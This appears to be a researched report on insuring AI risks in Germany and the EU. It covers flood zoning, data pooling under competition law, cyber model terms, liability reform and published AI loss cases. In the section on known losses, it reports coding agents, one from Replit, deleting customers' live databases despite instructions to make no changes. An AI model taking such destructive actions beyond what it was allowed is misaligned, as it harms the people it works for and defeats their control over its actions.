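Claims history is a poor guide to flood risk, since a house by a river can go forty years without flooding and then be badly damaged. After each major flood, Germans called for flood insurance to be available everywhere. Insurers developed a zoning system called ZÜRS, which they needed before they could offer it, according to schadenprisma (2003), a journal on loss prevention. They have used its four hazard classes since 2001, as the insurer ERGO (2026) notes in a factsheet.

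The classes depend on how often water is likely to reach an address, so an insurer can price a house that has never flooded. The GDV's *Gefährdung durch Hochwasser* shows how 22.6 million addresses were distributed across the classes in 2025. The last column below assumes that a flood causes €50,000 of damage.

| Class | Expected flooding | Share of addresses | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
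| 1 | None from larger rivers, on current data | 92.4% | None from this source |
| 2 | Less than once in 100 years | 6.1% | Under €500 |
| 3 | Once in 10 to 100 years | 1.1% | €500 to €5,000 |
| 4 | At least once in 10 years | 0.4% | €5,000 or more |

Without the zones, an insurer would have to charge everyone the same. Suppose the yearly chance of a flood is 0.5% in class 2, 3% in class 3 and 10% in class 4. The average expected loss across all addresses is then about €52. A premium of that amount would be far below the expected loss for owners in class 4 but more than the expected loss for most others. If only owners in classes 3 and 4 bought the policy, the insurer's expected loss would be about €2,400 per house. The zones prevent this adverse selection, though insurers can also use them to identify houses that are too expensive to insure.

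River zones don't account for cloudbursts, which can flood cellars far from any large river, so the GDV added three classes for heavy rain. According to the housing trade magazine Wohnungswirtschaft heute (2021), about 12% of addresses in 2021 were in the highest class, which covers buildings in valleys or near streams.

### Why insurers may share losses but not prices

Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbids companies from making agreements that restrict competition, unless the agreements bring benefits that customers share. For insurers, a regulation called a block exemption specified which agreements were exempt from this ban. The last version, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 267/2010* (2010), allowed insurers to compile past claims jointly, provided the results were non-binding, did not identify any insurer or customer, and were available on reasonable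 terms to any insurer that asked, including newcomers. The compilations could not include administrative costs, expected profits, investment income or allowances for contingencies, or indicate what any insurer charged.

Insurers could pool their evidence on the expected-loss part of the premium formula, but each had to work out every other charge alone. A large insurer may have enough claims to manage without the pool, but a small or new one does not. Sharing data on past losses therefore lets more companies compete, though they would have no reason to do so if they also agreed on prices. The Commission also wanted the statistics broken down as finely as was actuarially sound, because narrower categories give each insurer more room to set its own prices.

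The exemption expired on 31 March 2017. Insurers had warned that large companies might stop sharing data if the law became less certain. In its review, *On the functioning of Commission Regulation (EU) No 267/2010* (2016), the European Commission accepted that no single insurer seemed to have enough data to price risks accurately. But most respondents had not put a figure on the harm they predicted, and the Commission doubted that a little legal uncertainty would make insurers give up data sharing they called indispensable.

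Since then, insurers and their federations have had to judge for themselves whether each arrangement complies with general competition law. In *Insurance Block Exemption Regulation expired* (2017), the law firm Simmons & Simmons expected little change for data sharing, because the Commission's general guidelines followed the same principles. The GDV's continued work supports that prediction. Eight years after the exemption ended, its driver assistance study used the data behind its regular non-binding risk calculation. The firm's *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* explains that under the current guidelines, from 2023, members of a data pool should in principle see only their own data and the combined result.

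The more relevant loss for AI is the automatic protection for joint cover. The old regulation let insurers form a pool for a genuinely new risk for three years, whatever their combined market share. The Commission considered three years long enough to gather a claims history. Insurers could still form a pool to cover AI losses today, but they would have to satisfy themselves that it was lawful.

### Model terms and the cyber precedent

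Statistics are only useful if everybody counts the same thing. If two insurers define "cyber incident" differently, they can't sensibly add up their claims, and a broker can't easily compare their policies. Model terms give insurers a common wording to start from. The block exemption stopped covering these terms in 2010, but the GDV still publishes them for optional use.

The legal article *Die aktualisierten Allgemeinen Versicherungsbedingungen für die Cyberrisiko-Versicherung* (2025) compares the 2017 and 2024 versions of the GDV's cyber terms. The current version, *Allgemeine Versicherungsbedingungen für die Cyberrisiko-Versicherung (AVB Cyber)* (2024), covers financial losses from an "information security breach". Such a breach occurs when one of five listed events impairs the availability, integrity or confidentiality of the policyholder's electronic data or computer systems: an attack,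 unauthorised access to data, interference with a system, a breach of data protection law, or malware.

In return, policyholders must give each user a separate login, install security updates promptly and back up their data at least weekly, so that no single system or user level can alter or destroy both the originals and the copies. Because customers must do this, underwriters have a more uniform group of risks to price.

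The GDV uses safety standards for the same purpose in older lines of business. It owns VdS, which writes standards for equipment such as sprinklers and burglar alarms and certifies products and installers. A certificate gives the insurer better evidence than a questionnaire, because an owner who reports having sprinklers may have a system that would not put out a fire. VdS also publishes VdS 10000, an information security standard for small and medium-sized firms.

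Much of the cyber wording limits insurers' losses from a single cause. The terms exclude losses when an outside provider's service fails and leaves the policyholder's data or systems unavailable. They also exclude losses from failures of infrastructure such as power supplies and internet networks. Without these exclusions, one long outage could produce claims on thousands of policies. A separate clause treats several losses from the same breach as one insured event, but only within a single policy, so it doesn't limit claims from other policyholders.

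The terms also exclude cyberattacks by a state if they disrupt critical infrastructure in any country, though the insurer must prove the state's involvement. This exclusion is much more specific than the war exclusions Merck's insurers relied on after NotPetya. Other exclusions cover ransom payments, stolen assets, breaches of discrimination law and, unless the parties agree otherwise, copyright infringement.

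Insurers adapt the GDV's model terms as they like. Mannheimer Versicherung's *Allgemeine Versicherungsbedingungen 2024 für die Firmen-Cyberversicherung* (2024) follows their structure closely. Another insurer's policy, *Allgemeine Versicherungsbedingungen für die Cyberversicherung (AVB Cyber)* (2021), extends the definition of a breach to analogue data. The law firm Clyde & Co reports in its *Quarterly Update 04/2025* (2025) that more and more insurers cover fraud, such as a forged order from the chief executive to transfer money, although the GDV's terms do not. These insurers' policies differ on whether the fraudster must first have broken into the policyholder's own systems. The model terms have given the market a common vocabulary, but buyers still have to read each policy to see what it covers.

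Many AI failures would fall outside the cyber terms. If a chatbot promises a customer a refund that the company doesn't offer, nobody has attacked anything, and none of the five triggers fits. If a hiring tool rejects older applicants, the discrimination exclusion applies. If a robot injures a worker, the loss is a bodily injury, which the terms do not count as a financial loss. The case is harder if an AI agent, a system that acts with little supervision, deletes its owner's customer database. The terms list "interference" with a computer system as a trigger, and the definition does not explicitly require the interference to be malicious or come from outside. A policyholder could argue that the agent's mistake qualifies, although the drafters may not have considered such a case.

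Model terms for AI would therefore need a different trigger. Cyber insurers can usually ask whether somebody broke in, but an AI system can cause a loss while working as built. The drafters would have to define what counts as a wrong output, and decide who judges it and by what standard.

Neither the GDV nor Insurance Europe is known to have published model insurance terms for AI, pooled statistics on AI losses or a safety standard for AI systems, though such work could exist in circulars to members. The driver assistance study and the cyber terms are the closest public precedents. The federations have also lobbied on liability law, and much of their other public work on AI concerns systems that insurers themselves use.

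### Is a regression an AI system?

In 2025 and 2026 the federations argued that one of their oldest pricing tools should not count as AI. A generalised linear model, or GLM, estimates from past claims how much each characteristic of a customer changes the expected loss. In a common version, the model adds up a coefficient for each characteristic to get the logarithm of the expected loss:

ln(expected loss) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

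Adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers, so the result is a tariff like the one for the Polo. For example, a coefficient of 0.095 for a region corresponds to a factor of about 1.10, so customers there have an expected loss about 10% higher than otherwise identical customers elsewhere. Logistic regression, a related model, estimates the probability of an event, such as a customer making any claim.

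The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers and users of AI systems, and its definition of AI determines whether those duties cover insurers' generalised linear models. In February 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that, in the GDV's reading, excluded linear and logistic regression from the definition. Some national authorities were less sure. In December 2025 the GDV's *Positionspapier zur Definition eines KI-Systems nach Art. 3 Ziffer 1 KI-VO* asked the Commission to confirm the exclusion. It argued that people choose the data and the model and interpret the results, and that anyone can read from the coefficients how each characteristic affects the outcome.

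The Commission then took the opposite approach. In a letter of 5 May 2026, *KI-Verordnung* (2026), the GDV complained that the Commission intended to classify linear and logistic regression as AI. Germany's finance ministry had supported the insurers, but an attempt to settle the matter in negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, had failed. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Insurance Europe made the same case to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, citing EIOPA's warning that a broad definition would draw supervisors away from newer and less well understood systems.

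One of the GDV's arguments is weak. Its letter describes simple statistical methods as relying exclusively on rules that people have defined. People do choose which characteristics go into a GLM, but the coefficients come from the data, much as they do in machine learning. Before the AI Act, the GDV itself wrote in its *Position Paper on the Draft Ethics Guidelines For Trustworthy AI* that traditional actuarial methods "might already partly fall within the definition of AI".

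The argument from transparency is better. A supervisor can see that a region adds 10% to the premium and ask why, which is much harder with a large neural network. The federations want less regulation for their members, but EIOPA, which does not share that interest, also supports the exclusion. A transparent tariff can still be unfair, for example if its postcode factor disadvantages an ethnic minority. The GDV replies that discrimination law and insurance supervision already cover such cases.

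The GDV also calls the extra work for insurers "immense". That is most plausible for life and health insurance, where the AI Act treats systems that assess or price individual customers as high-risk and imposes its strictest requirements on them. It does not classify systems for pricing motor and household insurance as high-risk, so calling a GLM "AI" would matter much less for the Polo's premium.

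## What have the federations asked of AI liability law?

The dispute over regression models was about rules for insurers' own software. The federations have also lobbied on who owes damages when an AI system harms somebody. A liability insurer pays the damages its policyholders owe, so a new liability law can increase what it pays out even if the number of accidents stays the same.

### How a liability rule changes the price

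Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, use the example of a restaurant robot that drops hot food on a guest. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 restaurants with such robots, and the robots injure 100 guests a year at an average cost of €50,000 each. The harm totals €5 million a year, but how much of that the insurer pays depends on the law.

Under fault-based liability, a restaurant owes damages only if it was careless, and the guest normally has to prove that. Say the restaurant was careless in 40 of the 100 accidents and guests can prove it in 20 of those. If the law reverses the burden of proof, the restaurant has to prove that it took care. Guests then win all 40 cases of carelessness, and perhaps another 20 in which the restaurant took care but can't prove it. Under strict liability, the restaurant pays whether it was careless or not.

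| Liability rule | Accidents the insurer pays for | Expected loss per restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, and the guest must prove it | 20 | €100 |
| Fault, and the restaurant must disprove it | 60 | €300 |
| Strict liability | 100 | €500 |

Rules on disclosing evidence also affect the price. A guest who can obtain the robot's logs may prove carelessness that would otherwise stay hidden, and the insurer pays lawyers to review the logs even when the restaurant wins. A legal cap on damages matters mostly for rare, very large losses.

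An insurer can work with any row of the table if it knows which one applies. Suppose a new statute is so vague that courts are equally likely to adopt the rule in the first row or the second. The insurer should expect 40 claims on average, but the real number will be near 20 or near 60. Insuring more restaurants would not reduce this parameter risk, because one ruling applies to them all. Faure and Li therefore treat certainty about who is liable, and for what, as a condition of insurability.

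They also note that legislators hesitate to impose liabilities that nobody can insure. Insurers therefore have political influence when they call a liability uninsurable.

### From compulsory insurance to easier proof

In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. Operators are roughly the companies that run a system, though the term could also include some that support it in the background. Operators of high-risk systems would have had to carry liability insurance, while operators of other systems would have been liable only if they were at fault. According to Faure and Li, the Parliament also wanted compensation for significant immaterial harm and rejected using public money to fill gaps in insurance. An expert group had recommended something similar in 2019.

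The Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, was much more cautious. It kept fault-based liability under national law but made fault easier to prove. Courts could order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that the defendant had broken its duties. They could also presume causation unless the defendant disproved it. For example, if an applicant showed that an employer had failed to monitor its hiring software as the law required, the court could presume that this failure led the software to reject the applicant. The applicant would still have to prove the resulting damage.

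Compulsory insurance survived only as a topic for a review, due five years after the member states had put the directive into national law.

### Insurance Europe's case for withdrawal

Insurance Europe first asked for the proposed AI liability directive to be limited to high-risk systems and to actual failures of those systems. On 31 October 2024, eight days after the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that covers AI, Insurance Europe (2024) called on the Commission to withdraw the proposal.

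In a longer paper of January 2025, Insurance Europe argued that the proposal overlapped with the new product liability rules and that the EU should first see how those worked. It called the threshold for disclosure too vague and warned of something close to American discovery, in which each side can demand extensive evidence from the other. It also thought courts would not know how to assess causation. It expected more lawsuits, and expected insurers to raise premiums or stop offering cover. It also opposed a plan by Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, to turn the directive into a regulation, which would have applied directly in every member state.

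The vagueness objection is reasonable for an insurer to make, as the restaurant example suggests. The federation's claim that the proposal would confuse victims is much weaker. The federation says victims might not know whether to sue under strict product liability or the fault-based directive, and that some would fail because they could not prove fault. But German victims already choose between product liability and ordinary fault-based claims. Without the directive, they would still have to prove fault in a fault-based claim, and would have less help doing so.

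The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025. Its stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement", according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025), an interview with Voss's adviser Kai Zenner. That reason doesn't show whether the federation's arguments persuaded anyone.

### Software becomes a product

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) became law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it. Product liability is strict, meaning that the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. But the product must still be defective, which means less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect, and the defect must have caused the harm.

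The German government's implementing bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), counts software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply one needed for safety.

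Several companies can be liable for the same accident. If a faulty component makes a product defective, the injured person can sue both the product's manufacturer and the component's. A company that substantially alters a product without the manufacturer's consent, and then puts it on the market or into service, becomes the manufacturer of the altered version. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is also liable, so the injured person may not have to sue abroad. If there is neither, a warehousing and shipping company can be liable, and in some cases a supplier or an online marketplace.

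Under the bill, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with a relevant safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely.

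The restaurant guest can use these rules against the robot's maker without finding out which line of code, or which pattern in a neural network, misdirected the soup. But if the cause was the restaurant's misuse of a robot that had no defect, the guest would have to claim against the restaurant under other law.

The German bill also removes the cap on a manufacturer's total product liability for personal injury, which was €85 million according to osna.fm's *Germany to Tighten Product Liability Laws*. If one software defect injured 1,000 people at €150,000 each, the manufacturer would owe €150 million instead of €85 million. An insurer that had sold it a policy with a €50 million limit would pay €50 million in both cases, so the manufacturer would bear the extra €65 million and might want to buy a higher limit next time.

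Claims can also arrive late. Liability generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Cyber insurers recovered from bad estimates by raising prices at renewal. A product liability insurer can do that too, but it cannot charge more for earlier years that its policies still cover.

### Did Germany meet the deadline?

Germany's justice ministry presented a first draft of the new product liability law on 11 September 2025, according to *Product liability extended*, a summary by DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce. The government sent its bill to parliament in February 2026. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced that the Bundestag would vote on 8 October, and the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms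 that the Bundestag passed the law that week. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that the new rules would apply from 9 December, as the EU requires.

Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that, five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

Even in Germany the change will be gradual. The bill keeps the old law in force for products that reached the market by 8 December 2026, so insurers will handle claims under both sets of rules for years.

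### What the GDV asked for

Because the directive was already EU law, the GDV asked the German government to add nothing to it. It commented on the ministry's draft in *Stellungsnahme zu dem Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025) and on the government's draft in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (January 2026). In both, it argues that the EU had tilted the law too far against manufacturers. It says supporters of the reform had claimed there were systematic gaps in victims' protection but could not demonstrate them empirically.

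The GDV expects longer, more complicated and more numerous lawsuits. It says the cost will be considerable, though nobody can yet quantify it in detail. In its bill, the government estimates that the disclosure rules, which account for a small part of this cost, will cost companies about €26,000 a year in total. That is so low that the government must expect few disclosure orders, or very cheap ones. The estimate doesn't cover the damages and legal fees that insurers would pay, so the GDV's prediction remains untested.

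The GDV asked for as little compulsory disclosure as the directive allows, because German law has no general disclosure procedure and companies need to protect trade secrets. Insurers' customers had similar worries, and the chambers of commerce criticised the rules in the DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The bill partly addresses the objection by limiting courts to ordering necessary and proportionate disclosure and allowing them to classify information as secret. Defendants can also demand evidence from claimants, which should help insurers resist weak claims.

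The federation cared particularly about the development-risk defence, which the directive lets member states restrict. It protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the science and technology of the time. A refrigerator maker that used CFCs before 1974 is the sort of manufacturer it protects. The GDV says the defence has become more important for keeping product liability insurable, and Faure and Li warn that removing it could make some AI risks uninsurable.

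The government kept the defence, but the defence will protect software companies less than it protects makers of products such as kettles. It depends on when the product leaves the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send out updates keeps control. A chatbot's developer could therefore be liable for a defect that researchers discovered only after launch.

Germany's drug law complicates the GDV's argument. According to the federation's own statement, pharmaceutical companies have been liable since 1976 even for side effects that nobody could have recognised when the drug went on sale, and they must have financial cover for that liability. The GDV wanted this law left unchanged. The arrangement may not transfer to AI, because drugs are a narrower class of product than software, but it shows that a market can survive for half a century without the development-risk defence.

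### Is there a gap in protection?

The federations' claim that nobody has proved a gap should be assessed separately for different kinds of harm. For injuries and damage to private property, the revised product liability rules achieve much of what supporters of an AI directive wanted, and Insurance Europe has a fair case for waiting to see how they work. It is slightly awkward that insurers had criticised these rules as excessive before citing them as a reason the EU needed no others.

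Many other AI losses remain outside the product liability rules, which compensate only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of harm. A company has no claim under them if an AI agent deletes its customer database. Neither does an applicant who loses a job offer because of a biased hiring tool, or someone who loses money by following a chatbot's bad advice.

Zenner's main argument for the abandoned directive was that it would have addressed bias, discrimination and hallucinations (false statements that a model generates as if they were fact). The directive would have made proof easier, but only for people who already had a fault-based claim under national law. German law rarely compensates purely financial losses caused by carelessness outside a contract, so the directive would have done little for people with such losses.

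Insurance Europe replies that there is no proof that such losses will be central to future AI claims. But court records are a poor place to look for that proof. Suppose a hiring tool unlawfully rejects 1,000 people, none of whom can find out why. Nobody sues, so the record shows no cases, just as it would if the tool had treated everyone fairly. Supporters have not measured the gap either. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) presents the EU's reforms as growing recognition of a structural liability gap, particularly in victims' access to evidence. This is evidence of what legislators believed, which is not the kind the GDV asked for.

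Zenner's economic figures are inconclusive. He cites a European Parliament study that put the benefit of overhauling the EU's civil liability rules at up to €498.3 billion by 2030, but this is an upper estimate for a much broader reform. He also cites the Commission's estimate that insurance already covers 85% of products and services sold in the EU, but a product's insurance can exclude the AI loss in question.

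### The argument over compulsory cover

Insurance Europe has consistently opposed compulsory AI insurance. It says such schemes work only when the risks are similar, insurers have enough data and want to compete for the business, and reinsurers can take on enough of the risk. It argues that AI has too many different uses to meet these conditions. Authorities also lack a register of AI operators, like the public one for cars, that they could use to check who is insured. The federation fears that compulsory cover would raise premiums and increase moral hazard, and it wants insurers to remain free to decide what they cover and on what terms.

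The academics Faure and Li also reject the Parliament's 2020 plan, but for partly different reasons. They think the state should require insurance only where an activity could cause serious damage that the liable company could not pay for. Suppose an operator has assets of €2 million and a 1% yearly chance of causing €20 million of harm. The expected harm is €200,000 a year, but the operator can lose no more than its €2 million, so its expected loss is only €20,000. A safety measure that costs €50,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent €100,000 of expected harm. But it would reduce the operator's expected loss by only €10,000, so the operator has no financial reason to buy it.

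If the operator must insure the full €20 million and the insurer can verify the safety measure, adopting the measure should cut the premium by about €100,000. Compulsory cover would then lead to more care, contrary to Insurance Europe's warning about moral hazard. The warning is correct when insurers can't tell careful operators from careless ones, and Faure and Li agree that this may be a serious problem with AI.

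The Parliament's category of "high-risk" AI doesn't single out companies that might be unable to pay damages. The EU classes recruitment software as high-risk because it can violate people's rights, but one unfair rejection is unlikely to bankrupt an employer. A robot that badly burns several guests might well bankrupt a restaurant. A mandate based on the Parliament's category could make the employer buy cover it doesn't need while exempting the restaurant.

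Faure and Li share Insurance Europe's concern about missing data, but they worry that compulsory insurance would in effect let insurers license AI. Insurance Europe wants insurers to be free to refuse a customer, and if the law required insurance, a refusal would keep the AI system off the market. Faure and Li would therefore accept other proof that a company can pay, such as a bank guarantee, its own reserves or a risk-sharing pool. BP, for example, had no insurance cover for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and paid from its own resources. Shipowners cover one another through mutual associations, and many hospitals pool malpractice risks. Accepting these alternatives would avoid most of Insurance Europe's objections, because no insurer would have to sell cover.

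The variety of AI systems is a good argument against one insurance mandate for all of them, but not against mandates for particular uses. In most European legal systems, a self-driving car already needs the same liability insurance as any other car. A crash victim can claim directly from the insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the software's developer. Faure and Li recommend tying any new duty to insure to a single activity in this way, because requiring everyone in the supply chain to insure against the same accident would multiply the cost. A mandate for developers of frontier models is a separate question because the potential losses are much larger.

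### Do the new rules make AI easier to insure?

A later article, *The insurability of AI-related risks* (Li and Faure, 2025), concludes that the EU's new laws help insurers assess AI risks but also create new legal and causal uncertainty, along with adverse selection and moral hazard. The German bill, for example, settles a dispute by counting software developers as manufacturers, but underwriters don't know when a judge will find proof "excessively difficult" or a defect "likely". Rulings should reduce this uncertainty over time, and the bill requires appeal courts to publish their final product liability judgments online.

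The presumptions about causation may cause insurers more lasting trouble. Faure and Li had warned that if defendants must disprove causation, some will pay for harm their systems didn't cause, because an opaque model can be as hard for its developer to explain as for the victim. The new rules don't go that far, since the claimant must still show that something was probably wrong, but they move some of the cost of not understanding AI from victims to manufacturers and their insurers.

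Victims may end up paying part of that cost anyway. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability can leave the people it protects worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. Manufacturers pass liability premiums on to buyers through higher prices, and compensating a victim through a lawsuit usually costs more than doing so through the victim's own health or accident insurance. The argument is weaker for victims who never bought the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot.

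Insurers have an interest in this debate. Insurance Europe's members account for about 95% of European premium income, and if the law tightens suddenly, claims rise on policies they have already priced. In the longer run, stricter liability gives companies a reason to buy more insurance. Visser acknowledges in *Risks from new technologies can be dealt with under existing EU liability* that new liabilities "open the door to developing new kinds of products". Visser, who chaired Insurance Europe's working group on liability while working for the insurer HDI Global, still argued that existing law was adequate.

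A mandate would also bring insurers customers, so a wish for more sales doesn't easily explain why they oppose one. Their opposition fits better with a wish to choose their customers and set their own terms, which a mandate might restrict. The German product liability law contains no general insurance mandate, but people in the business already see an opportunity to sell cover. On 1 December 2026 a commercial press release, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), urged brokers to check their business customers' policies for gaps before the law took effect.

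## What losses have AI systems caused so far?

Insurers have published almost nothing about what AI policies have paid out, which is where an underwriter would start when pricing AI cover. Insurers normally track claims in a loss development triangle, a table that shows how the total cost of claims on each year's policies grows as later claims come in. Leung and colleagues found no published triangle for any of the AI products they examined. Two specialist sellers, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, had less than two policy years of experience by mid-2026. Munich Re has backed guarantees of AI models' performance since 2018 but does not publish the detailed results.

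Outsiders have to rely on court cases, databases of incidents and a few surveys.

### Five known losses

In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer travelling after a death in the family that the airline would refund part of the fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument that Air Canada was not responsible for what its chatbot said, and ordered the airline to pay about C$810, including interest and fees. According to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services, may cover a chatbot's errors. The award was small enough that it would almost certainly have fallen within the deductible.

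The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024. An employee in Hong Kong transferred the money to criminals after joining a video conference in which deepfakes (synthetic video and audio of real people) impersonated the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The criminals are liable, but a victim can rarely collect from them. Losses like Arup's fall under crime insurance, or under a cyber policy that includes fraud. A broker quoted in Leader's Edge (2025) says many cyber insurers now add wording to confirm that they cover this kind of incident.

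In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to make no changes. The customer recovered the data, and nobody published a figure for the loss. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a similar case from April 2026, in which a coding agent deleted production databases at the company PocketOS. The customer bears such a loss first and can recover money from the agent's maker only as far as their contract allows. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability. A cyber policy might pay to restore the data, if its wording covers mistakes by authorised software as well as attacks. If the customer sues, the maker would claim on its own errors-and-omissions insurance.

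A fourth type of loss is bodily injury. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case, including product liability claims, proceed in May 2025. The company and its co-defendants, including Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, so no court decided who was liable. General liability insurance usually covers bodily injury, though some insurers now exclude injuries caused by generative AI.

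The largest known sum is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers over pirated copies of books, and it has little to do with a malfunction. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest copyright settlement in history. It covered roughly 500,000 books, at about $3,000 each. Media liability or intellectual property insurance might cover such a claim, but an insurer could argue that the downloading was deliberate, and liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing. EconoFact notes that Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own money, though it is unclear how much.

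### Incidents and lawsuits point to different harms

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined one database of generative AI incidents and another of lawsuits. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, they found that 599 of the 713 incidents (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of the 249 lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

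The two databases differ partly because a person harmed by a deepfake may never find out who made it, while an author with a copyright complaint knows which company to sue. Many incidents would not lead to an insurance claim anyway. A fake video of a politician may mislead millions of voters without costing any policyholder money, but it counts as one incident, as the Arup transfer does.

Everything else accounts for only 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that deployers rarely appear in these data. An insurer asked to cover a hospital's scheduling assistant or a retailer's chatbot would find few comparable cases.

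In a larger dataset, incident counts poorly match the cover on sale. In a companion paper, "Coverage Without Casualties?", Leung and colleagues linked 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026 to their list of 55 types of threat. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but insurers publicly claimed to cover it in only three of the products the team had studied. They claimed to cover model drift in seven, though the team found no incidents of it. Model drift is the gradual loss of accuracy as real conditions move away from a model's training data.

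Model drift can cause losses that never make the news. If a bank's credit model slowly gets worse at recognising risky borrowers, the bank makes more bad loans, but there is no single event for a journalist to report. The bank may not even know that the model is the cause. Drift may be easier to insure than deepfake fraud, since the insurer can test the model's accuracy against an agreed threshold.

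Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, coded 357 AI incidents from April 2025 to March 2026 by whether standard cyber precautions would have helped. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that none would have helped in 329 of the incidents (92%), and that they would have helped partially in the other 28. The figure is high partly because databases of AI incidents include biased decisions and chatbots' false statements as well as break-ins, and requiring a second proof of identity at login does not stop a chatbot from inventing a legal citation. Still, the result suggests that cyber insurers would learn little about most of these risks from the questionnaires they have developed.

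### Why an incident is not a claim

An insurance claim has a date, a policyholder and eventually a cost, and the insurer knows how many other policyholders made no claim. Incident databases seldom provide all of this. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged three public databases and combined records of the same event, which left 1,901 incidents. It labels each incident by its type of risk, the people or things affected, the level at which the harm occurred, and the organisations that provided or deployed the system, but the labels don't include the amount of money lost.

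It can even be unclear which company is responsible. In one incident, hackers exploited an AI system at Meta, and one of the databases lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers. An insurer would have to separate them, because Meta might have a liability policy and the hackers would not.

Selective reporting also distorts comparisons between companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records of AI agents' failures, warns that its counts do not estimate how common such failures are. One independent research site supplied the largest block of records, and companies that disclose more appear more often. If one company reported all ten of its failures and another reported only one of its fifty, the first would look ten times as risky in the catalogue, despite having a fifth as many failures. The counts also don't reflect the size of an event, because a malware campaign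 gets one record however many victims it has. For 390 of the 487 records, the original source did not report whether any safeguards had worked.

The longer history of cyber incidents does not solve the problem. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) used 10,037 public cyber incidents to check whether its list of ways an AI agent can cause losses had missed anything important, but deliberately did not estimate claim rates from them. A hacker who steals customer records and an agent that emails them to the wrong person may cause the same kind of damage, but nothing suggests that they do so equally often.

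The available loss figures are old because cases take a long time to resolve. Air Canada's chatbot gave its wrong answer in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tribunal ruled more than a year later. In the Character.AI case, almost two years passed between the boy's death and the agreement to settle. By the time the cost of such a case is known, the developer has usually replaced the model, sometimes more than once.

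### Claims, lawsuits and a survey

According to IAPP, the insurer Coalition analysed nearly 200 cyber claims from 2023 to 2025 and found that 5% of those about web privacy, ten claims at most, involved chatbots. These claims alleged that chatbot providers had intercepted conversations without consent, and relied on a 1969 Florida wiretapping law. They did not depend on the chatbot saying anything false, so an underwriter who had tested only its answers would have missed the risk.

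Other insurers may have received AI-related claims without counting them as such. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes four scenarios from the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM: a payment fraud using deepfakes, a data breach involving AI, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. Each would trigger different policies. Unless claims handlers record that AI was involved, a deepfake fraud will look like any other fraud in the insurer's accounts.

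Lawsuits are easier to count, but the totals vary with the definition. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports on a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, which sells AI liability insurance. The study counted more than 700 generative AI lawsuits in the United States from 2020 to 2025, nearly three times as many as in the RAND study. The yearly number grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but from a very low base, before ChatGPT existed.

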